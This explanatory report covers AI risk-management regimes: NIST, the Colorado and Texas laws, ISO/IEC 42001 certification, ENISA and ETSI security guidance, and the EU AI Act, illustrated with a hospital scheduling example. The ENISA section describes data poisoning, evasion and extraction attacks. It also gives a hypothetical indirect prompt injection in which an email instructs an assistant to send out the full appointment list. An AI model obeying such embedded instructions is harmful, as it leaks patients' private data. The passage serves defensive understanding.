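The order has limited legal effect. It covers websites, reports, letters and other non-statutory documents, and according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it uses the existing statutory definition of AI unchanged. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition of super intelligence and on the references to AI in existing statutes, which only Congress can change.

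NIST has adopted the new term unevenly. The day after the order, it renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", meaning AI agents. A company that searches federal guidance only for "AI" could now miss relevant documents.

### Credit under state law

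Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed and replaced, offered the clearest legal benefit for using NIST's framework. It required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with the framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law that repeals and replaces the act, ending that reward. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law replaces the duties on risk management and impact assessment with notices, explanations and human review for the people affected. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that it removes the old act's affirmative defences. The new law is due to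 take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Texas has such a provision in force. Its AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). Among other things, it prohibits the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. The penalty for a violation that can't be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000.

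A company has a defence against liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. For example, a clinic that follows the profile could use this defence if its own review found that it had forgotten to tell patients about an AI tool that reads their scans, but not if it learned of the problem from the attorney general.

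The credit is even narrower in practice, because a company that discovers a violation through testing or a complaint gets the same protection without following any framework. Several of the prohibitions also apply only to intentional conduct, and under the law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. So the hospital's unreliable flags for older patients would probably not violate the discrimination rule.

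The Texas provision refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, so if NIST revises the profile to follow the Action Plan, the Texas benchmark will change without a vote in the state legislature.

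## ISO/IEC: a management system that can be certified

Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that an organisation can fail, because an outside auditor can withhold the certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't measure how well its software predicts.

ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). The first edition still seems to be current. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a reference page from early 2026, lists no amendments and none planned for that year.

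### Six standards, two sets of requirements

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to a family of standards. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an auditor can fault an organisation only for failing to meet a "shall" statement.

| Standard | Subject | Role in certification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Terms and a general model of the lifecycle | Its definitions apply within 42001 |
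| ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) | Lifecycle processes | Optional reference |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Managing AI risk | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | The AI management system | Requirements for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Impact assessment | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Auditing and certifying AI management systems | Requirements for the certifier |

ISO/IEC 23894 fills gaps that were deliberately left in ISO/IEC 42001. For example, 42001 requires a process for assessing risk but barely describes one, whereas 23894 describes one by applying the general cycle of ISO 31000 to AI. Any organisation can adapt this guidance to its own situation (IEC, 2023). TrustThink's reference page *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) lists the standard as not certifiable.

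ISO/IEC 42005 does the same job for impact assessment, the documented study of how a system may affect people, groups and society. According to IEC (2025), it covers how to carry out an assessment, when in the lifecycle to do it, and what to document. BSI advertises that the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), also includes a classification of harms and benefits and a template.

### Clauses 4 to 10

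The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and anyone seeking certification must meet them, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024). India adopted the standard unchanged, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) has the same wording. Suppose the hospital buys its appointment software ready-made and wants a certificate.

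Under clause 4 (context), the hospital determines which laws apply, what role it plays for each AI system, and which requirements of patients, staff and others it will address. It then sets the scope, or boundary, of its management system. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant. The White House has told NIST to remove that subject from its framework.

Clause 5 (leadership) requires top management, here the hospital's directors, to establish an AI policy, provide the resources, and make someone responsible for reporting to them on how the management system performs. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.

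Under Clause 6 (planning), the hospital sets risk criteria, assesses and treats its risks, and assesses the effects of its software on people. It also sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". One objective could be that patients over eighty don't wait longer than other patients.

Clause 7 (support) covers people and documentation. The hospital needs evidence, such as training records, that the people whose work affects its AI are competent. Clerks who double-book appointments have to know the AI policy and what happens if the hospital doesn't meet the requirements.

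Under clause 8 (operation), the hospital carries out what it planned. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes "are proposed or occur". The impact assessment is triggered by changes that "are proposed to occur". Read literally, the clause would require a new risk assessment, but not a new impact assessment, after an update that the supplier makes without notice. This is probably loose drafting, and a careful hospital would redo both.

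Clause 9 (evaluation) requires the hospital to decide what to measure and how, to audit itself at planned intervals with impartial auditors, and to present the results to top management. Clause 10 (improvement) deals with failures to meet a requirement, which ISO calls nonconformities. If an internal audit finds that nobody compared the software's results by age, even though the hospital's own plan required it, the hospital has to run the missing comparison, find out why nobody did it, check whether other systems have the same gap, and review later whether the fix worked.

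None of these clauses sets a maximum error rate or a minimum level of fairness. The hospital sets those limits itself, as it would under NIST's framework, but it has to write them down, follow them, and show the records to an outside auditor.

### From a risk to a control

The impact assessment in clause 6 determines what the software's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and society. The hospital must then consider the results in its risk assessment, which covers consequences for the hospital as well as for individuals and societies. The standard doesn't specify how much weight the hospital must give those results.

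Suppose the impact assessment finds that a manager who is short of specialist appointments might offer them only to patients with good attendance scores. In the risk assessment, the hospital estimates how likely this is and how much harm it would do, then compares those estimates with its risk criteria. If the criteria rule out any new barrier to specialist care, the hospital has to treat the risk.

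For the treatment, the hospital first determines which controls it needs. It then compares its list with Annex A of the standard, a catalogue of 38 controls, to make sure that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one. The catalogue has nine groups:

- policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the system lifecycle
- data
- information for outsiders
- use of the system
- suppliers and customers

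The hospital can add its own controls, and for some risks it will have to. For instance, Annex A has no separate control for retiring an AI system. It mentions decommissioning only as one of the tasks for which an organisation should document the staff and skills it uses.

The hospital records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Valid reasons for excluding a control include that the risk assessment shows no need for it and that no law or other outside rule requires it.

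For the rationing risk, the hospital includes control A.9.4, which requires it to ensure that people use the system as intended. The hospital justifies including this control with the finding about specialist appointments. It lets only booking clerks see the scores, and it logs who views them and for which clinic.

The hospital excludes control A.6.2.3, which requires documentation of a system's design and development. It argues that the supplier designs and trains the model, that its own staff don't alter it, and that no law requires the hospital to keep such records. It includes A.10.3, on suppliers, and uses it to demand adequate documentation from the supplier. If the hospital's technicians later adapt the model, the reason for the exclusion no longer applies, and the hospital has to revise the statement.

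An organisation can exclude only Annex A controls in this way, not the clauses. If the hospital left out A.5.4, on assessing effects on individuals, it would gain very little, because clause 6 also requires that assessment.

An authorized manager must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. If patients later complain about the rationing, the hospital should be able to show who accepted the risk and what that person knew at the time.

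### Getting the certificate

ISO writes the standards but doesn't inspect anyone. Private certification bodies carry out the audits and issue the certificates.

The hospital begins with its scope, because the certificate covers nothing outside it. For example, a certificate issued to the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", in consulting services and in internal processes. It refers to the version of the statement of applicability dated 12 March 2026 and states that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A clinic that buys Auditdata's software can learn from the certificate that the company manages the AI it works with. The wording is less clear about whether the scope also includes AI features in the product, so the clinic would have to ask.

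The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judges whether the hospital is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the hospital does what its documents describe. If the plan calls for comparing results by age every quarter, the auditor can ask to see the last two comparisons. The hospital must correct any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

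Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to the training company AI CERTs. These audits are lighter than the initial certification audit. Auditdata's certifier made its decision on 9 April 2026 and must return by 9 April 2027. An organisation needs a fuller renewal audit to keep its certificate after the third year.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is partway through this cycle. It announced certification for four services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe, in November 2024, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The announcement doesn't cover AWS's other AI services, which a customer who reads only "AWS is certified" could easily miss.

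### Who checks the auditors

Certifiers are paid by the organisations they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. To limit this problem, national accreditation bodies check certifiers against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and now also against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. ISO (2025) published the latter in July 2025. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation body uses to review certifiers, includes a rule that a certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Without this rule, an auditor could have to assess a colleague's work.

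AWS already had its certificate eight months before ISO published these AI-specific rules. The early certifiers worked without a common standard for auditing AI management, though their certificates weren't necessarily worse.

Accreditation is still fairly scarce. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers for this standard. Some large certifiers hold several accreditations. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, is approved by the US, British and Dutch accreditors. Buyers should therefore look for the accreditor's name on a certificate as well as the certifier's.

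### How many certificates there are

There is no reliable count of certified organisations. The training company NovelVista repeats an estimate of about 350 by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official worldwide total. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 early that year. Both companies have a commercial interest in the standard, and ISMS.online uses its low figure to argue that customers should hurry.

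GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists certificate numbers from ISO's annual survey for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation bodies also have a global database of certificates, but it has gaps. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, tells certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it won't object if they don't take part.

The same survey counted 96,709 certificates for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, perhaps two or three hundred for every AI certificate. But some very large companies hold AI certificates. CEPA, a policy institute that works on relations between Europe and the United States, names Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM alongside AWS.

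### The case for a certificate

The main advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that an outsider can check whether a supplier meets its requirements. If the supplier promises to keep an accredited certificate that covers the appointment software, the hospital can verify this every year without employing an AI expert. A promise to "follow NIST" would commit the supplier to very little. CEPA calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark", but accepts that it doesn't guarantee accurate answers or prevent misuse.

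Many organisations also know the method already. ISO gives its management standards the same clause numbers, titles and core terms. The 2024 survey counted 1,474,118 certificates for quality management under ISO 9001. A hospital certified to ISO 9001 already has internal audits, management reviews and a way to control documents, which it can extend to AI instead of starting again. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends this because safety, security and privacy concern the whole system, not only the part that uses AI.

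The certificate also works across borders, so a hospital in Osaka can ask a supplier in Tallinn for a document that both understand. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, and the Estonian standards body EVS sells it as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001. This doesn't make it a harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, for which the European bodies have written a separate text. JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026) adopts the rules for certifiers in Japan, also without technical changes. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has run the arrangement under which accreditors recognise one another's work, according to the certification company TRECCERT.

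How often buyers ask for it is harder to establish. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers now request proof when they take on a supplier, but it gives no figures and sells training in the field. The general pattern is plausible. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses about standards of every kind, and lists supplier requirements among the reasons organisations give for using standards day to day.

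### Objections

The most serious objection is that the organisation chooses both the scope of the certification and the criteria for acceptable risk. The hospital could limit the certification to the chatbot that answers questions from its leaflets, leave out the appointment software, and put the certificate on its website. It could also decide that an extra six weeks' wait is acceptable.

Defenders of certification can answer that the scope is printed on the certificate, and they can cite NIST's argument against a single risk limit for everyone. The hospital must also design its assessment process to give consistent and comparable results, so it can't easily be strict about one system and lax about another. This is a decent answer for a large customer, which can write the scope into the contract and ask to see the statement of applicability. It helps patients much less, because risk criteria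 don't appear on the certificate and the hospital decides who may see the results of its impact assessment.

A second complaint is that the texts cost money, whereas the OECD and NIST give theirs away. ISO/IEC 23894 costs 155 Swiss francs and ISO/IEC 42006 costs 159. If the other four cost about the same, the whole set comes to more than 900 francs. The usual defence is that sales pay for writing and maintaining standards. The price hardly matters to a company about to pay for an audit, and CEPA expects consultants and auditors to be the real burden on small suppliers. The price matters more to people who don't want a certificate, such as a patient or a local journalist who has to pay to find out what the hospital's certificate required.

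The third objection concerns who writes the standards. A draft international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2025), so a few rich countries can't push one through. But committees develop most of the content before the vote. Their experts need time and often travel money, which usually come from their employers. A large technology company can provide these more easily than a patients' group or the standards body of a small country.

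The lack of openness in ISO's AI committee is a better reason for concern than its American secretariat. ISO circulates its committee drafts inside the committee, whereas NIST published the comments on its framework. A patients' group that wants a stricter rule on impact assessments has to go through its national standards body, and it needs a member with time to attend the meetings. Critics sometimes point out that the American standards institute, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat, as the cover of a draft from ISO (2025) shows. This is weak evidence of American control, because a secretariat does administrative work and is supposed to be neutral.

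## ENISA: security for AI in three layers

ENISA's work on AI deals mainly with the danger of an intruder taking control of a system, such as a hospital's appointment software. This can happen even if the hospital holds a certificate for its AI management system. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023) sets out ENISA's framework.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the accompanying technical standards were unlikely to be ready in time. As a stopgap, the Commission asked ENISA to collect good practice and find out what national authorities already required. The resulting framework is voluntary guidance.

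### The three layers

Polemi and Praça treat an AI system as one more asset alongside an organisation's computers, networks and data, so they start with ordinary security and add to it.

The first layer, cybersecurity foundations, applies to any computer system that hosts or supplies AI. The organisation lists its assets, identifies the threats to each, and chooses controls by weighing their cost against the risk. The threats include floods, power cuts and human error as well as attackers. Hardly any of this is new, and Polemi and Praça refer to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and to ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of security controls, for the method. For the legal duties, they cite EU laws such as the NIS 2 Directive, on the security of essential services, and the General Data Protection Regulation.

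The second layer covers what is particular to AI. It adds training data, model parameters and the tools for building models to the list of assets. The organisation also has to repeat its risk assessment throughout the lifecycle, because a system that keeps learning can become less secure even if its code doesn't change. This layer relies on the AI Act (then a proposal), NIST's AI framework, ISO's security standards and a list of AI threats from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

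The third layer adds advice for particular sectors. It covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which Polemi and Praça found relevant guidelines. Banking is missing. Much of the layer is a reading list of other bodies' documents, but the pages on cars include five hypothetical attacks from an earlier report by ENISA and the Commission's research centre:

- changes to images that make the car misread street signs or lanes
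- poisoned training data for the detection of stop signs
- interception of messages to the part of the system that plans the car's movements
- rogue software sent to many cars from a manufacturer's hacked servers
- jammed sensors or faked satellite positions

Only the first two exploit the way a model learns or interprets images. A car maker that protected only the model would still be exposed to the other three.

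### What ordinary security misses

Firewalls, passwords and virus scanners keep intruders out and detect malicious code. Some attacks on AI need neither a break-in nor malicious code.

Poisoning happens mainly in the data stage. Someone who can add or alter training records can teach the model a false pattern. If false records show that patients from one clinic never turn up, the appointment software will learn to double-book that clinic. Polemi and Praça recommend cleaning the data and using as large a training set as possible, so that a few bad records matter less.

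Evasion attacks happen during operation. The attacker makes a small change to an input, perhaps too small for a person to notice, that causes the model to give a wrong answer. For example, a slightly altered scan could cause a model that reads scans to miss a tumour. Developers can partly defend against evasion while building the model, by training it on such altered examples.

Extraction also happens during operation, often through ordinary queries. An attacker who compares the answers to many queries may be able to copy the model or work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Each query looks legitimate, so the hospital has to limit who can query the model and how often.

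Hostile instructions can also reach a system through the content it reads. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and Polemi and Praça don't list it. Suppose the hospital has an AI assistant that reads patients' emails and changes their bookings. An email might contain a sentence telling the assistant to send back tomorrow's full appointment list. The assistant might do it, because language models don't reliably distinguish text they should process from instructions they should obey. The attack happens during operation, but the possible damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to see and do, which is decided during planning and design.

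### The survey of national authorities

For the Commission's other request, Polemi and Praça sent a questionnaire to national authorities that deal with cybersecurity or AI. Its 30 questions, 14 of them mandatory, covered skills, research and testing, cooperation, infrastructure and regulation. They received ten replies.

Two countries offered guidance on security and risk management through the AI lifecycle. Three said that AI incidents are reported through the normal procedure for security incidents. One required public bodies and all companies except small ones to keep a register of their AI systems and the measures that keep them safe. None reported having auditors or certifiers for AI security, or requiring companies to update their risk assessments as systems change. Polemi and Praça concluded that the authorities' readiness was low.

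Ten replies are few for a union of 27 countries, and authorities with something to report were probably more likely to answer, so the average across the EU may have been worse. Several respondents were also waiting for the AI Act's requirements. The survey is therefore decent evidence of how little existed before the act, but it is of little use for judging the situation today.

### The case for starting with ordinary security

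The best argument for ENISA's approach is that a model is only as safe as the system that hosts it. According to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, AI systems never function alone and are open to the same attacks as other computer systems. For example, an intruder with a clerk's password can change the scores in a booking database without having to fool the appointment software.

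Some evidence suggests that ordinary attacks are more common. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks participants identified were on the surrounding infrastructure, while 2.1% of participants reported evasion and 1.4% poisoning. These figures are probably too low, since a victim of poisoning may never notice it. They also date from before companies connected language models to their email and files.

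Organisations can also build on their existing legal duties. NIS 2 requires organisations in 18 critical sectors, including health, to manage their security risks, and a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers financial firms. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two laws as a strong baseline against security risks, including those related to AI. A hospital that already has a list of its systems and an incident plan can add the appointment software to both, which is cheaper than setting up a separate AI programme.

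### What the framework leaves out

The framework is a year older than the AI Act, and parts of it are out of date. Polemi and Praça describe high-risk AI systems as those that process personal data, which is not how the act defines them. A company that relied on this description could easily misjudge its legal duties. They also wrote that no new standards or laws were needed, only guidelines, good practices and tools. European standards bodies have since written or drafted two standards on this subject.

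A more basic limit is that the framework addresses security much more than fairness or wrongful decisions. Polemi and Praça count bias and lack of fairness among the threats to an AI system, and they define transparency to include people's ability to challenge an outcome, but they give far more detail on stopping attackers than on either of these. Their advice on controls for bias amounts to telling developers to reduce it. If the appointment software wrongly flags patients over eighty because the hospital trained it on poor records, there is no attacker to stop, and those patients would still lose their slots even if the hospital followed nearly all of the security advice.

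### The request for a practical guide

ENISA has an Advisory Group of outside experts, whose opinions are not binding on the agency. In June 2025, the group's paper *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) asked for much more concrete help: a practical guide to securing AI systems, a toolbox for managing risk, minimum security standards for different kinds of system, and model clauses for purchase contracts. It also asked for a simple worksheet for small organisations, which often have no security management or risk policy to build on. ENISA's layered approach helps these organisations least, because they lack its first layer.

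The group also wanted standard procedures for recovering from an attack. If someone has poisoned the appointment software, last night's backup may contain the poisoned model too. The hospital may have to retrain the model and check the new version for hidden flaws left by the attack.

ENISA has since shifted its focus to attackers who use AI. In a July 2026 paper on the most advanced models, ENISA (2026) warns that AI now finds flaws in software faster than organisations can fix them. One company told ENISA it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With advanced AI tools, the number then rose to about 500 a day. ENISA mostly advises organisations to fix flaws faster, detect intruders sooner, and design networks on the assumption that someone has already broken in. The paper touches on the security of AI itself, for example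 by recommending protection for devices on which AI agents work, but it is not the practical guide that the group asked for.

Under the action plan, ENISA is to issue guidance from the third quarter of 2026 on defending against AI-powered attacks and on using AI safely in security work. It is also to publish advice on using available AI models securely, which is closer to what the group requested. For poisoning and prompt injection, the European Commission refers organisations to the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be secure.

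Certification is also difficult. Polemi and Praça found no evaluation methods on which to base a security certificate for AI products. ENISA then planned a study of the options, and Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, listed retraining and continuous learning among the challenges. A certifier who has tested a model can't easily vouch for it after it is retrained.

### ETSI's 13 principles

The most specific European text so far is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard also known as EN 304 223. It builds on guidelines from British and American security agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI also lists ENISA's framework as a reference for four of its 13 principles. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions and follow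 the lifecycle in five phases:

| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Train staff; design for security; assess threats; keep people responsible | Give the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs |
| Secure development | Protect assets, infrastructure and supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | Record where public training data came from |
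| Secure deployment | Inform and support users | Tell users how the system uses and stores their data |
| Secure maintenance | Provide updates; monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete data and settings when retiring a system |

Several of these requirements address the attacks that ordinary security misses. If the hospital's email assistant can open only the booking of the patient who wrote, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal the full list. A record of sources lets a developer check whether data reported as poisoned went into the model, though it won't prevent poisoning. ETSI also gives retirement its own principle, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has no separate control for it.

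ETSI assigns security responsibilities by role. The supplier of the appointment software is a developer, and the hospital is a system operator. Both must manage security risks, and the hospital must test the software before using it, with the supplier's support. Like ISO, ETSI separates requirements from recommendations, and the difference matters when the supplier replaces its model. The supplier must notify the hospital of security updates, and the hospital must tell its users before it updates a model. But ETSI only recommends that the supplier offer a preview of the new version and test a major update as thoroughly as a new model. It also recommends, but does not require, independent security testers.

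This conflicts somewhat with ENISA's expectation that providers of critical services may have to install fixes automatically because human approval takes too long. Automatic installation may be reasonable for a flaw in the booking database, but if the update changes the model itself, the hospital needs time to check that its cut-off score still picks out the right patients.

The standard does little for the patients. ETSI recommends supporting "affected entities" after a security incident, but defines them, presumably by mistake, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Like NIST's framework, the standard also lets each operator set its own risk tolerance, and the operator may take the cost of controls into account.

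ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard is voluntary and free to download. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU law, so following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A separate CEN-CENELEC standard, *prEN 18282*, is intended to cover security for the act. The draft went to national bodies for comment in May 2026, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027.

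### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST also addresses AI security, starting from general cybersecurity. On 16 December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, also known as IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). This is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not of its AI Risk Management Framework. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the profile adds AI considerations to the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes, so an organisation that already uses the framework can keep the same structure.

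The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" means protecting AI systems, such as the hospital's appointment software. "Defend" means using AI for protection, for example to spot an intruder in the network. "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing emails to the clerks. ENISA's framework and ETSI's standard mainly cover "Secure", and ENISA's July 2026 paper mainly covers the other two.

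The profile is unfinished. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cybersecurity Insight*, expect the next version to be another public draft. Until NIST finishes the profile, a hospital that wants specific requirements for securing its AI can use ETSI's standard.

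## The EU AI Act: risk management as a legal condition for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act makes risk management a legal condition for selling high-risk AI systems in the EU, whereas NIST's framework and ETSI's security standard are voluntary. A company that sells a high-risk system without meeting the act's requirements will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Authorities can also order the system off the market.

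The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and those for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. According to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, the act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and most AI systems pose little or no risk. High-risk systems fall between these two groups, and most of the act's duties apply to them.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

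The first route is through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes, for example, software that sorts job applications.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. Software that predicts missed appointments so that a hospital can double-book slots is probably not covered by Annex III. But the annex does include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential services, including health care. A version sold to decide which patients a public hospital offers its scarce specialist appointments would therefore probably be high-risk.

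A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, kept this registration requirement but simplified it. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so the supplier of the specialist version couldn't rely on it, because that version predicts each patient's behaviour from past records.

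The second route to high-risk status covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. A program that checks scans for tumours would usually qualify as a medical device.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term covers software that stops a hospital lift's doors from closing on a patient. It excludes software that only makes the service more efficient, such as by sending lifts to the busiest floors, unless a fault in it could endanger people. The AI requirements for cars, aircraft and now machinery come mainly from their own sector laws.

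### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run and document a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle. For the specialist version of the appointment software, the supplier would have to:

1. Identify and analyse the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when hospitals use the software as intended. One risk is that wrong predictions keep patients over eighty from seeing a specialist.
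2. Estimate and evaluate those risks, and also the risks from misuse that the supplier can reasonably foresee. A hospital might let the score overrule a doctor's judgement of urgency, for example.
3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data from hospitals already using the software.
4. Adopt measures against the risks, starting with the design. The supplier must eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what it can't eliminate, and give hospitals information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual isn't enough if the supplier could have fixed the model.
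5. Test the software before release, using metrics and thresholds that it chose beforehand. This makes it harder to calculate several measures of fairness and report only the favourable one, which NIST's framework would allow.
6. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

The provider must also consider whether the software is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the provider doesn't have to solve the hospital's shortage of specialists.

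Article 9 doesn't specify how much residual risk is acceptable. The supplier decides first, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but an authority can examine that decision and disagree with it.

### Provider duties and deployer duties

Article 9 is one of several connected duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the act, marks what changed in 2026. The main duties are as follows:

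| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and check the data for bias |
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limits and known risks |
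| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain them |
| 17 | Provider | Run a documented quality management system |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| 27 | Some deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
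| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

The Act roughly assigns each duty to the party able to carry it out. The supplier controls the model and its training data, so it must make the software accurate and possible to oversee. The hospital decides which clerks use the software and on whom, so it must assign the people who oversee it and must stop using it if it seems dangerous.

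Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. A public hospital would have to describe how it plans to use the software, which patients the software could affect, how it could harm them, and what the hospital would do if that happened. Since the amendment, the hospital can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose. Suppose the hospital buys the ordinary scheduling software and a manager starts using it to ration specialist appointments. If that new use is high-risk, the hospital takes on all the provider's duties. The original supplier must help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its software must not be turned into a high-risk system. Suppliers have good reason to put that restriction in every contract, and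 a hospital that overlooks it could end up with duties it cannot meet.

### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data but gives no test for either. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for most of the act. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

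From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that believes the system breaks the law must show that it does, for example with evidence that the software fails older patients. A provider that doesn't follow the standard must itself show that its system complies.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

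The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft released for comment, defines quality as compliance with all the act's requirements for providers. A company following the draft identifies which rules apply to its system, writes a strategy for meeting them and makes named people responsible. The company also sets procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and incident reports. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect. A small company can do this on a smaller scale, and a medical device maker can add it to its existing quality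 system.

Annex ZA links EN 18286 to the provisions of the act that the standard is meant to cover. The main one is Article 17, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The supplier of the specialist software can therefore use the standard to show that it has proper procedures, but must show separately that the software is accurate, secure and fair enough.

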